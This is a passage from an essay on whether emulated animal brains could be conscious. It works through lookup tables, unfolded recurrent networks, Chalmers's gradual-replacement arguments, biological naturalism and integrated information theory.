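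Sandberg's rule has another gap. An emulation may have the original's capacity to suffer and still enter states that the original never does, as the fault in the fly rig shows. No healthy fly has 410 neurons firing at full speed for its whole life, so nobody can judge what that state would be like, if it is like anything, from how a fly would feel. Early emulations of larger animals will probably contain many such errors, and some could cause states worse than anything the living animal goes through. Their makers can at least pause the program while they look for the fault.

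## A lookup table that behaves exactly like an animal

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable response to everything that could happen to it and looks up the right one each time. A trained virtual insect might have internal activity like an injured bee's, but this machine would have almost none.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) uses a lookup table to argue against the view that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. By "intelligent", Block meant having thought or reason. An hour of typing allows only a finite number of conversations, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one party's replies make sense. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second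 sentence. It repeats this after each of the judge's remarks, using only conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any hour-long test.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He would call Martians intelligent even if their processing were quite different from ours, but he considers looking up answers too simple to be thinking.

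He also extended the argument from typing to whole bodies. Suppose a Martian's eyes work like film cameras and send grids of black and white dots to its brain. The number of possible grids is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could therefore store a movement for each sequence.

A lookup table could also reproduce an animal's behavior, at least in principle. Suppose the animal has eight sensory channels, each either on or off, so that it can receive 2^8 = 256 possible inputs at each time step. Over 100 steps, there are 256^100 = 2^800 possible input histories, or about 7 × 10^240. The table needs an entry for each, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If a step lasts 15 milliseconds, as in Eon's program, this table would control the animal for only 1.5 seconds. A real fly has thousands of sensory neurons, so its table would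 have to be far larger.

### A table small enough to check

A much simpler, imaginary creature pulls back when something touches it, then ignores any further touch for one moment while it recovers. Four rules describe it completely.

| State | Touch? | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | No | Nothing | Ready |
| Ready | Yes | Withdraws | Recovering |
| Recovering | No | Nothing | Ready |
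| Recovering | Yes | Nothing | Ready |

A lookup table can replace these rules for the first three moments of the creature's life. It records the inputs so far, with 1 for a touch and 0 for no touch, and finds the matching row. The last column, which the lookup table doesn't use, gives the creature's state when the latest input arrives.

| History | Stored response | Creature's state |
|---|---|---|
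| 0 | Nothing | Ready |
| 1 | Withdraws | Ready |
| 00 | Nothing | Ready |
| 01 | Withdraws | Ready |
| 10 | Nothing | Recovering |
| 11 | Nothing | Recovering |
| 000 | Nothing | Ready |
| 001 | Withdraws | Ready |
| 010 | Nothing | Recovering |
| 011 | Nothing | Recovering |
| 100 | Nothing | Ready |
| 101 | Withdraws | Ready |
| 110 | Nothing | Ready |
| 111 | Withdraws | Ready |

The stored responses match the creature's in all 14 rows, but they have different causes. The creature ignores the second touch in 11 because it is recovering, while the table gives the same result because somebody wrote "nothing" in that row. If the creature lost its ability to recover, that one fault would change its response to both 101 and 111. Making the same change in the table would require editing the two rows separately. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*,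 show formally that inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish a table from the system it copies, so they add internal interventions of this kind.

Few people would think either version of this creature has a mind. Block's argument depends on both a difference in causes and the judgement that looking things up is never thinking.

### Objections to the table

Nobody could build such a table for a real animal. Block argues that this doesn't matter, because behaviourists were defining intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample can refute a definition. His argument works against a definition, but behaviour can still be good evidence of how it is produced. Since no table could cover a fly's whole life, a virtual fly that coped with a long series of situations its makers hadn't foreseen would have to be doing something other than looking up responses in a table.

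A short test in a simple world is less convincing. Block suggests that a small table could converse as well as most people if it also used tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. The short script that critics proposed as a replacement for the brain of Eon's fly is a similar trick.

Dennett suggested to Block that a system should count as intelligent only if it gives sensible responses without a search that grows exponentially as the task gets longer. The table would fail this test. Block replied that the suggestion concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system.

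A determined behaviourist can instead accept that the table has a mind. To show that good performance can mislead, Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But this trick would fail if one grandmaster left, so a behaviourist can explain why the man's good play is misleading without examining his inner processes. The table would not fail until its entries ran out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

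That reply depends on some difference between the machine's conversation and a thinker's, so it seems hard to apply to an animal's lookup table, which by design produces every movement the animal would make.

Perhaps the thinking took place earlier, when somebody filled in the table. Block agrees that if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But programmers couldn't make up the entries for a fly, because nobody knows what a fly would do in every case. A single fly lives through only one history, so they would need to run an accurate emulation through every possible history and record what it did. If emulations can feel, making the table might involve an enormous amount of feeling, even if using it involved none. But the table's origin can't fully explain why it doesn't think. Block points out that a machine produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent,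 because its processing would be just as simple.

The table also has a time limit, which real behaviour doesn't seem to have. The creature's four rules work for ever, but its table covers only three moments, and adding a fourth takes 16 more rows. A smaller table that used only the last three moments would be wrong at the fourth touch in a row, because row 111 would produce a withdrawal when the creature would be recovering.

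Block answers that people have a time limit too, because they die, and that a table could in principle cover a whole lifetime. One could object that death has nothing to do with how a person chooses what to say. Block accepts that people probably have an unlimited capacity that the table lacks, if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory. But describing that capacity requires talking about mechanisms inside the person, which a behaviourist can't do.

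### Unfolding a recurrent network

Neural networks can produce the same behaviour from different mechanisms using far fewer resources than a lookup table. In a recurrent network, signals can return to neurons they have already passed through, while in a feedforward network they only travel onwards. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), an introduction for biologists, explains how to "unfold" a recurrent network into a feedforward one. Engineers copy all the neurons once for each time step, and each copy sends its signals to the next copy instead of back to itself. The two networks behave the same way for as many steps as there are copies.

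The two-state creature needs only one neuron, which fires at a touch unless it fired a moment earlier:

w(t) = 1 if touch(t) = 1 and w(t − 1) = 0; otherwise w(t) = 0

This neuron is recurrent because it inhibits itself. To unfold it for three moments, we can use three neurons, connect the touch sensor to each in turn, and let the first inhibit the second and the second inhibit the third. These three neurons give the same responses as the table's 14 rows, but no signal returns to the neuron that sent it. Unfolding 100 moments takes 100 neurons, while a table would need more than 10^30 rows.

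*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence against theories that tie consciousness to recurrence. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and conscious sight begins when later areas send signals back. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-effect structure, also implies that feedforward networks are never conscious.

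The argument assumes that scientists learn about experience through reports and other behaviour. For any recurrent network, a feedforward one could give the same reports. Scientists can't use brain activity to tell whether the two differ in experience, because they are still trying to discover which activity matters. If defenders of a theory that consciousness requires recurrence accept that the feedforward network is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can support them, so Doerig and colleagues consider the theory unscientific.

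They imagine a surgeon replacing the parts of a brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming spikes with the same outgoing spikes as the original tissue, so the patient still says they enjoy the sound of drizzle. A recurrence theorist would have to say that the patient's hearing is no longer conscious, although the rest of the brain works exactly as before.

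A large enough recurrent network can also produce any behaviour if engineers train a readout on it, much as Brunton's team did with the worm's wiring. Doerig and colleagues suspect that brains are recurrent because feedforward equivalents usually need many more neurons and wouldn't fit inside a skull. If so, recurrence could be a useful sign of consciousness in humans without being what consciousness consists of. They conclude that a theory should describe consciousness by "what it does, and not how it does it".

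### Does the argument prove too much?

*When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) objects that the same reasoning would rule out the functionalist theories that Doerig and colleagues want to protect. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. A lookup table could produce the same behaviour without sharing information in this way.

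In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022), three of the original four researchers replied to earlier critics that if we define the workspace by its function, the table has one too. Usher and colleagues think this amounts to behaviourism, and they seem to be right. The 14-row table has nothing that corresponds to recovering, and it is even harder to see how a table could make information available to many processes.

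*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) turns the problem into a dilemma for theories of consciousness in general. Most theories predict experiences from what happens inside a system, while experimenters infer them from reports. If the predictions and inferences are independent, someone can always substitute a system that gives the same reports but has different insides, and the theory's prediction will no longer match the experience inferred from the reports. If a theory derives its predictions from the reports, the predictions and inferences can never disagree, so no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

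Hoel (2025) proposes in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that theories based on continual learning can avoid this problem. He cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a feedforward network with fixed connections can't serve as a general replacement for a recurrent one whose connections change with experience. This defense would cover a living fly, which learns, but not Eon's fly, whose synapses never change. Block's table still seems to be a problem, because its entries cover whole histories, so it can store different responses for an animal that has learned something and one that hasn't.

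Usher and colleagues also doubt that unfolding is as general as Doerig and colleagues claim. A recurrent network can stay active without any input, as a brain does in dreams, and its output depends on its current state as well as its input. The two-state creature can be unfolded only because we know its starting state and how long it has to run.

They object mainly to relying so heavily on behaviour. People know from their own case that they are conscious, and can reasonably infer that someone with a similar brain sees a bright object in plain view, even if that person reports nothing. Researchers could also use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent activity in their own brains and notice whether their experience changed. Herzog and colleagues reply that such an experience can count as scientific evidence only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. Even if the magnetic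 pulse experiment worked, it would not show whether a feedforward replacement would feel anything, because it only tests what happens when a human brain loses some of its feedback.

### Testing an emulated animal

An accurate emulation of a fly's neurons would reproduce the feedback between those neurons, so it would be neither a lookup table nor an unfolded network. Its makers could confirm this by reading the program.

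Silencing neurons would also reveal that a network is unfolded. Destroying the two-state creature's single neuron permanently stops it from withdrawing, whereas the unfolded version can lose the second of its three neurons and still withdraw at the first and third moments.

Such experiments can't show whether the difference matters for experience. An emulated fly and its unfolded version would groom, feed and recoil identically, and Kleiner and Hoel treat behaviour as equivalent to a report in animals that can't speak. Researchers would have to test theories of consciousness on humans first, then decide whether the results apply to flies, and then whether they apply to a program.

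Usher and colleagues describe two ways to handle such cases. One is to say nothing about systems that differ greatly from humans. The other is to extrapolate from similarities, which requires an argument that the similarities are the ones that matter.

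## A brain replaced neuron by neuron

A lookup table or an unfolded network can match an animal's behaviour while working differently inside. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) considers a brain whose material changes while its inner workings stay the same. He argues that its qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the way red looks, would stay the same too.

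Chalmers claims that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences exactly like them. He calls this general claim the principle of organisational invariance. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and outside input, but not what the components are made of. The description is detailed enough if it determines how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description probably does this.

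### The fading argument

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of Chalmers's neurons with a silicon chip. Converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's output back into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. The chip does exactly what the neuron did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. After about 100 billion replacements, no neurons are left. Chalmers calls the resulting system Robot.

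His argument runs as follows.

1. Assume, in order to refute it, that Robot has no experience although its organisation is the same as Chalmers's.
2. A series of small replacements connects the two, and the organisation stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
4. It is very implausible that it vanishes at a single step.
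5. It is also very implausible that it fades.
6. So the assumption is probably false, and Robot has experience.

If experience vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron would end a rich experience. The surgeon could then turn the experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth with its replacement. Chalmers says that no known law of nature has such a break, and that any particular breaking point would be arbitrary.

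Chalmers argues against fading by imagining a subject called Joe, about halfway along the series, who is watching a basketball game with a headache. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red uniforms, and feels only the mildest twinge where Chalmers would feel throbbing. But Joe's organisation is the same as Chalmers's, so he still exclaims about the bright colours, complains of the throbbing and judges that he is experiencing both. Joe is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

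Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers points out that, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might notice the loss with horror and be unable to say so. Chalmers replies that the horrified thought would have to be a process in the brain, and every process there is the same as before.

He argues only that the laws of nature probably rule out an unconscious Robot, though one is logically possible. He does not claim to have proved the principle.

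### The switching argument

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from ours. It might see blue where Chalmers sees red, and systems between the two might see an intermediate color without being wrong about how vivid it is. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility.

Suppose the surgeon replaces the brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one stage must change the experience enough to be noticeable. The surgeon now builds a silicon version of the tenth replaced at that stage, installs it as a backup beside the original tissue, and adds a switch between them. Each time someone flips the switch, an apple on the desk changes colour in the subject's experience. But the organisation is the same either way, so the subject notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers calls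 this "dancing qualia" and finds it even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

He adds that the molecules in our brains change all the time. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be changing constantly without our knowledge.

Others find the scenario easier to accept. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a case in which the switch leaves the signals reaching the front of the brain exactly the same. He thinks it would not be at all absurd for the person to introspect and miss a real change in experience. Chalmers has changed his mind about which argument is better and now prefers the one about fading.

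### What the principle gives an emulated animal

If the principle is true, a sufficiently accurate silicon copy of an animal's brain feels whatever the animal feels. In the earlier example, someone gave a fly a 30 percent chance of feeling pain but gave its emulation only 12 percent. If they became certain that the principle is true and covers emulations, they would raise the 12 percent to 30 but no higher, because the principle doesn't determine whether the fly feels anything.

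The replacement argument also doesn't apply to a program that merely behaves like a fly. The sphinx and the lookup table have the wrong organisation. Shiu's brain model is closer, but it leaves out the differences between types of neuron, and the worm models leave out neuropeptides.

Another problem is that Chalmers limits his premise to conscious beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication", which seems to exclude flies and worms. Joe seems absurd because he has false beliefs about his own experience, but a fly presumably has no beliefs about its experience. If its pain faded as chips replaced its neurons, it would still escape from heat, and it would have no false beliefs about its pain.

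He does offer one consideration that doesn't depend on the subject having beliefs. In ordinary cases, poorer experience comes with poorer ability. A dog, for example, experiences colour less richly than we do and also distinguishes fewer colours. A fly with half its neurons replaced would break this pattern if it could still distinguish everything it used to but its experience had lost those distinctions. But a biological naturalist expects the pattern to break when silicon replaces living cells.

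The better argument about the fly starts with humans. If chips can support human pain, it would be strange if they could not support a fly's. Chalmers reasons similarly. He admits that a change at the edge of our attention might escape notice, but thinks it would be odd if the material mattered only for experiences nobody was attending to. This reasoning appeals to simplicity, so the argument is weaker for a fly than for a human, and it fails for both if it fails for Joe.

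### Could Joe be that wrong?

Ned Block thinks the argument begs the question. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block sees Joe's introspection as misfiring completely, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers says Joe's mind works as well as Chalmers's own because the two have the same organisation. But that answers Block only if organisation alone determines whether a mind is working properly, and a biological naturalist has no reason to grant this.

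The people Chalmers wants to persuade already distrust Robot when it reports vivid colours, so they have little reason to trust Joe, since half his brain is made of the same chips. *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism*, a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, runs the series backwards, swapping biological neurons into a silicon system. Someone who starts with the silicon system, sure that it feels nothing, will take its first reports to be false and won't be surprised if most are still false halfway through.

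Even so, the case of Joe shows that a biological naturalist may have to accept that a healthy-seeming, attentive person could be wrong about having a bad headache. Mogensen tries to avoid this conclusion by proposing that, halfway along the series, there is no fact about whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no other. Joe's experience therefore doesn't fade into a fainter one that he mistakes for the original, and consciousness doesn't stop at any particular neuron.

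The proposal assumes that an experience is a pattern of activity across much of the brain, so replacing some neurons doesn't remove part of the experience. It also assumes that the pattern must occur in a brain, much as a clear, drinkable liquid must be H2O to be water. It is vague how much of a brain can be silicon before it stops being a brain, so it becomes vague whether Joe is conscious. Mogensen escapes Chalmers's dilemma, but he must accept that a man could be cheering at a basketball game without there being any definite answer to whether the man feels anything.

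Sudden disappearance may also be less strange than Chalmers thinks. *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (Sebastián and Martínez, 2024) warns against assuming that abrupt changes always need abrupt causes. Slow pressure on a light switch, for example, does nothing until the switch snaps over. Chalmers considered such cases and replied that they always pass through intermediate values when examined closely enough, so experience would still fade. But if the intermediate stages were few and brief, hardly anyone in the series would be in Joe's position.

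### What a neuron does besides firing

Chalmers's surgeon needs a chip that does everything a neuron does. Rosa Cao has doubts about such a chip, arguing in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) that evolution has tangled the brain's information processing with its metabolism. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide diffuses through brain tissue and affects neurons that have no synapse with its source. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, directly control how fruit flies startle and how they move towards or away from chemicals. Chalmers says the surgeon would replace such cells too, but a connectome of neurons doesn't include what they do.

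Godfrey-Smith (2016) argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that if the chips can't do exactly what the neurons did, Joe's inner workings and behaviour will both change more and more as the surgeon proceeds. Chalmers's argument assumes that both stay fixed while experience fades, so its starting assumption would be false.

Electric fields are another difficulty. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, points out that the brain's electric field affects its neurons directly, without synapses. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes an experiment suggesting that large-scale electrical rhythms matter even in fly brains. Experimenters showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. The flies' brain activity usually followed the flicker of the large object, which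 they prefer. The experimenters then trained the flies to associate the small object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the small object, and their brains' own faster waves, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, synchronized with the small object's flicker.

Godfrey-Smith conjectures that these rhythms, together with signals across synapses, are central to felt experience. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the rhythms are linked to attention. Block asked him why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on our experience if such rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith called it a good question. He says he doesn't know whether nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*, have these rhythms.

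Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Parra's post, replied that hidden processes in neurons require only a more detailed simulation. Parra thinks the extra detail would make the computation far too slow. Cao likewise notes how much computing it takes to simulate two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond. A chip that slow would fail in a living brain, because the neurons around it would keep working at their normal speed. The makers of a whole-fly emulation can slow down its virtual world to match, but they may still need more computing power than anyone will ever have.

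If Cao is right that only living tissue could have a brain's organisation, the principle would never apply to a computer. As Cao and Mogensen both point out, this would not refute the principle, which is only a claim about what would follow if another system had that organisation.

### Which details have to match

Two copies of anything complicated will differ if you look closely enough. Godfrey-Smith asks whether a copy can take a millisecond longer over some step and still count as "perfect", and thinks the question has no good answer. Chalmers requires the copy to match the original in enough detail to determine behaviour, but behaviour also has fine details, such as raising an arm a millimetre higher.

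Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so a chip only has to do something the neuron might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed much the same standard for emulations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a neuron fires 10 milliseconds after an input, give or take 1. A chip that fires after 10.5 milliseconds meets the standard. But neurons change with use, and after a month this one might fire after 7 milliseconds while the chip still takes 10.5. Godfrey-Smith thinks such differences build up over time. This seems to be a reason to build a chip that also changes with use, which a model of a learning animal would need anyway. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his point about detail doesn't rule out a computer that reproduces everything that matters.

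If the match must be very detailed, only living brains will qualify, and perhaps not all of them. The two crabs whose stomachs kept the same rhythm with different synapses would not match each other. Cao acknowledges that very fine-grained functionalism leads towards the view that only biological creatures have minds.

A coarse grain causes the opposite problem, because nothing in the story of Joe requires the replaced parts to be as small as neurons. The surgeon could replace a whole region with a device that produces the same outputs in a different way, like the feedforward hearing implant that Doerig and colleagues imagined. Joe would still report the same things, so by Chalmers's reasoning his experience should stay the same. Pelczar uses a version of the switching argument this way to support his view that feeling depends only on a brain's inputs and outputs.

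But the surgeon could use small lookup tables and then merge them into bigger ones until the whole brain is Block's machine. Functionalists who deny that the table has a mind need to say where in the series the mind is lost. They could say that at some point the subject stops judging anything, so experience can disappear without anyone being mistaken about it. That seems reasonable, but it means that Joe could say the same words without making the same judgement. Chalmers needs the neuron-level match to guarantee that the judgement is the same.

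Scientists usually determine which details matter by experiment, and *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* relies on this method to identify a duplicate's relevant causal powers. To find out whether a detail matters for a neuron's spikes, researchers can remove it from a model and check whether the model still predicts the spikes. They can't test for experience this way, because removing a detail could eliminate the experience but leave the reports of it unchanged, and the detail would then appear not to matter.

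In the LessWrong discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, one commenter said they would be practically certain that an emulated person was conscious if tests showed that the emulated parts of synapses behaved like biological ones and the person reported no difference. Another asked why the copying should stop at synapses and not continue down to atoms. The reply was that a match at synapses is enough, and perhaps more than enough, because it would be an incredible coincidence if engineers who set out to copy synapses produced talk about consciousness from an entirely different cause. This is a good reason to be less worried about atoms in the human case, but an emulated fly could never provide the same evidence because flies don't talk about consciousness.

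### A chip in the brain and a number in a program

In Chalmers's series, a separate physical chip replaces each neuron. The chips next to any remaining neurons release real chemicals onto them. In an emulation on an ordinary computer, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which the processors read and update.

Engineers have built simple devices of the kind the surgeon would need. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a circuit from 1991 that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. In 2020, another group joined an artificial device to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. These devices do only part of what a neuron does. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that a perfect substitute would have to be more like a duplicate of the neuron, well beyond the electronics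 Chalmers has in mind.

Chalmers extends the series of replacements to argue that what holds for devices also holds for programs. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job. Fewer and fewer people then do the work, keeping written records of the neurons they stand for, until only one person is left. He thinks that if the marks on paper still affect one another in the same pattern as the original neurons, the whole system has the original experience, although the person doing the paperwork does not. A processor running an emulation is in much the same position as that person.

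This extension changes how the parts interact as well as what they are made of. The chips act on each other directly, whereas a mark on paper changes only when the worker reads the other marks and rewrites it. The marks may be components with the right causal relations, or only a record of what such components would do. Godfrey-Smith says that an artificial mind would need the relevant properties of nervous systems "realized in the artificial system, not just modeled". Integrated information theory also distinguishes a network of chips from a computer that calculates what the network would do. Someone can therefore accept that Robot sees red and still deny that an emulation does.

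### What experts thought in 2025

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They asked how likely it is that a computer system capable of subjective experience is possible in principle. The median answer was 90 percent, the mean 86.4 percent and the most common 100 percent. Participants considered brain simulations the most likely type of system to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first.

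Gradual replacement is one of the reasons participants gave in Caviola and Saad's survey for thinking digital minds possible. Caviola and Saad listed a reason if even one person gave it, and they didn't ask how convincing people found this argument, so the survey can't show how many people it had persuaded. Other reasons included the lack of evidence that experience requires biology. Participants also gave reasons to doubt that digital minds are possible, suggesting that experience might need a biological substrate or that no kind of computation is enough for it.

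The question was also ambiguous, as participants pointed out in their written answers, because it could be about what is logically possible or what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers's argument is about the laws of nature, so a participant who took the question to be about logical possibility could have answered 100 percent and still rejected his principle.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also told participants to consider only minds with roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare or more, so the 90 percent figure is not an estimate for an emulated fly.

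## A computer that runs an exact simulation of a brain

In 1980, John Searle wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulated mind to understand anything. His remark is relevant to the last stage of Chalmers's argument, in which a program replaces the chips.

Suppose a program reproduces a fly's brain exactly, including the neuropeptides and everything else that current models leave out. By the definitions used so far, the program is an emulation, though most people in this debate call it a simulation. Because it leaves out no detail, the disagreement is about whether calculating all the details is enough.

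Simulating some processes is enough to carry them out. When a phone simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3, it really does add them. A simulated stomach may work out exactly how much sugar a meal releases, but it doesn't digest any food. Anything that gets from 2 and 3 to 5 in the right way has done an addition, whatever it is made of, whereas digestion requires actual food.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a simulation of something is sure to be that thing only if computation is enough for it. He thinks computation is enough for chess and perhaps for much of intelligence, because intelligence is about what a system can do. The dispute is over whether computation is enough for consciousness, so Searle's comparison with a simulated storm can't settle it.

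A common reply to Searle is that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth points out that this assumes the simulated person can feel. Kanai and Ma make the more careful claim that simulated water can float a simulated body and dissolve simulated salt. That is true, but it doesn't tell us whether a simulated feeling is a real feeling, as a simulated addition is a real addition, or only a model of one, as a simulated meal is only a model of a meal.

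### Seth's case for life

Seth believes that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He first argues against the idea that a brain runs something like software. Engineers design computers so that a program doesn't depend on the details of the machine, but he agrees with Cao that evolution did not separate software from hardware in brains. For example, some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A program can copy the firing, but the computer contains no cell for it to protect.

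The function of a silicon chip can also depend on its material. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their parts lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. This supports what Seth says about evolution, but it also shows that function can depend on material in things that aren't alive.

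Seth's positive argument starts with perception. On a theory called predictive processing, the brain keeps guessing what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't fit. Seth thinks these guesses are what we experience. Some of them are about the body itself, such as its heartbeat or blood chemistry, and their main purpose is to keep the body within safe limits. He thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, while seeing a chair mostly just lets us know where it is.

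To stay alive, every cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and does not rebuild itself.

Seth connects the cell's self-production with the brain's guesses through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things resist falling apart. The principle defines the surprise of a sensation s as −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the organism's internal model gives it. If a fly's model gives a comfortable temperature a probability of 0.9 and dangerous heat a probability of 0.01, the comfortable temperature has a surprise of about 0.1 and the dangerous heat about 4.6. To stay alive, an animal has to keep its average surprise low.

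The fly can't calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by improving its guess or moving into the shade. Seth suggests that reducing free energy in perception and using energy in metabolism are, in some physical sense, the same process. If so, the guesses that make up experience are part of what keeps a body alive, and a conscious machine would have to be alive too. He accepts that others dispute both this equivalence and the larger claims of the free energy principle.

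Seth separates the claim that we can understand human consciousness only if we remember that we are living bodies from the claim that consciousness depends on living material. His argument supports the first claim much better than the second. Emotions may have evolved to keep bodies alive and still be possible in something that isn't alive, just as wings evolved in animals and also work on aircraft.

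Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who thinks consciousness requires living material has to identify what that material does for consciousness. If another material could do the same thing, cells would not be necessary. Self-production seems too slow to be what consciousness depends on, since neurons replace most of their proteins over days and an experience can begin and end within a second.

Seth cites a more promising candidate, proposed by the biochemist Nick Lane. Lane thinks that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, generate electric fields that may influence how neurons fire, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting these fields. If experiments confirmed this, biological naturalists could point to a specific process. Functionalists would then ask whether an artificial field could replace it.

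Seth calls his own case "not watertight" and allows that something without carbon could be alive in the relevant sense. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) are less cautious in *Position*. They treat experience as fundamental to reality and self-producing life as the necessary physical sign of experience, so they conclude that an AI can only mimic a conscious subject.

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues only that Ned Block's biological theory of consciousness is a serious possibility. The theory holds that consciousness depends on the particular machinery of our brains, perhaps on how they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can normally name only three or four letters in all, but if the experimenter picks a row afterwards, they can name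 three or four from that row, whichever it is.

Block concludes that people consciously see all twelve letters, although most of the letters never become available for them to report. If he is right, that would be a problem for theories that equate consciousness with availability. It would not show that consciousness has to be biological, because a functionalist could identify consciousness with some other function, such as processing within the visual system.

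Mandelbaum adds that drugs can make people calm or excited without changing their connectome. He recognises that this leaves two options, the biological theory and a functionalism that includes processes below the level of neurons. An exact simulation would include the drug's effects, so it could meet the requirements of that functionalism. He also worries that uploads without feelings would lack motivation and so do nothing. But an exact simulation of a hungry fly would still walk towards sugar, because its virtual muscles would receive the same commands as the fly's.

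### Four units and the computer that simulates them

Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, doesn't think consciousness requires life, but he denies that running the right program is enough. The theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have. One is unity, which means that a person sees the left and right halves of a scene in a single experience. Under the theory, a conscious physical system needs a matching feature, so its parts must affect one another in such a way that the system can't be divided without losing something.

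Two lamps in a room could be set up so that each copies what the other did a second ago, and two lamps in the next room so that each copies what it did itself. If all four start on, they all stay on, and the rooms look the same. But only the first pair is integrated, because only those lamps have a link between them that someone could cut.

The theory measures this with a number called φs, which is roughly how much of its influence over itself a system would lose if it were cut where a cut does the least damage. If some cut would remove none of that influence, φs is zero. A set of parts whose φs is higher than that of any overlapping set is a complex, and only complexes are conscious. Another number, Φ, measures how much experience a complex has. It adds up the causes and effects that the parts have within the complex, alone and in combination, and the ways these overlap.

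*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses these measures to compare a small network with a computer that simulates it exactly. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The network has four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer stores the units' states in four registers and the rules for updating those states in other registers. A selector circuit uses the current states to pick the next ones, and a clock determines when the registers change.

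| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for one step of the network | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The network and the computer go through the same sequence of states forever, so they are functionally equivalent. But P acts directly on other units in the network, whereas the register that stands for P in the computer can affect other registers only through the selector and the stored rules. The computer's causal structure is therefore completely different from the network's, and the theory identifies experience with causal structure.

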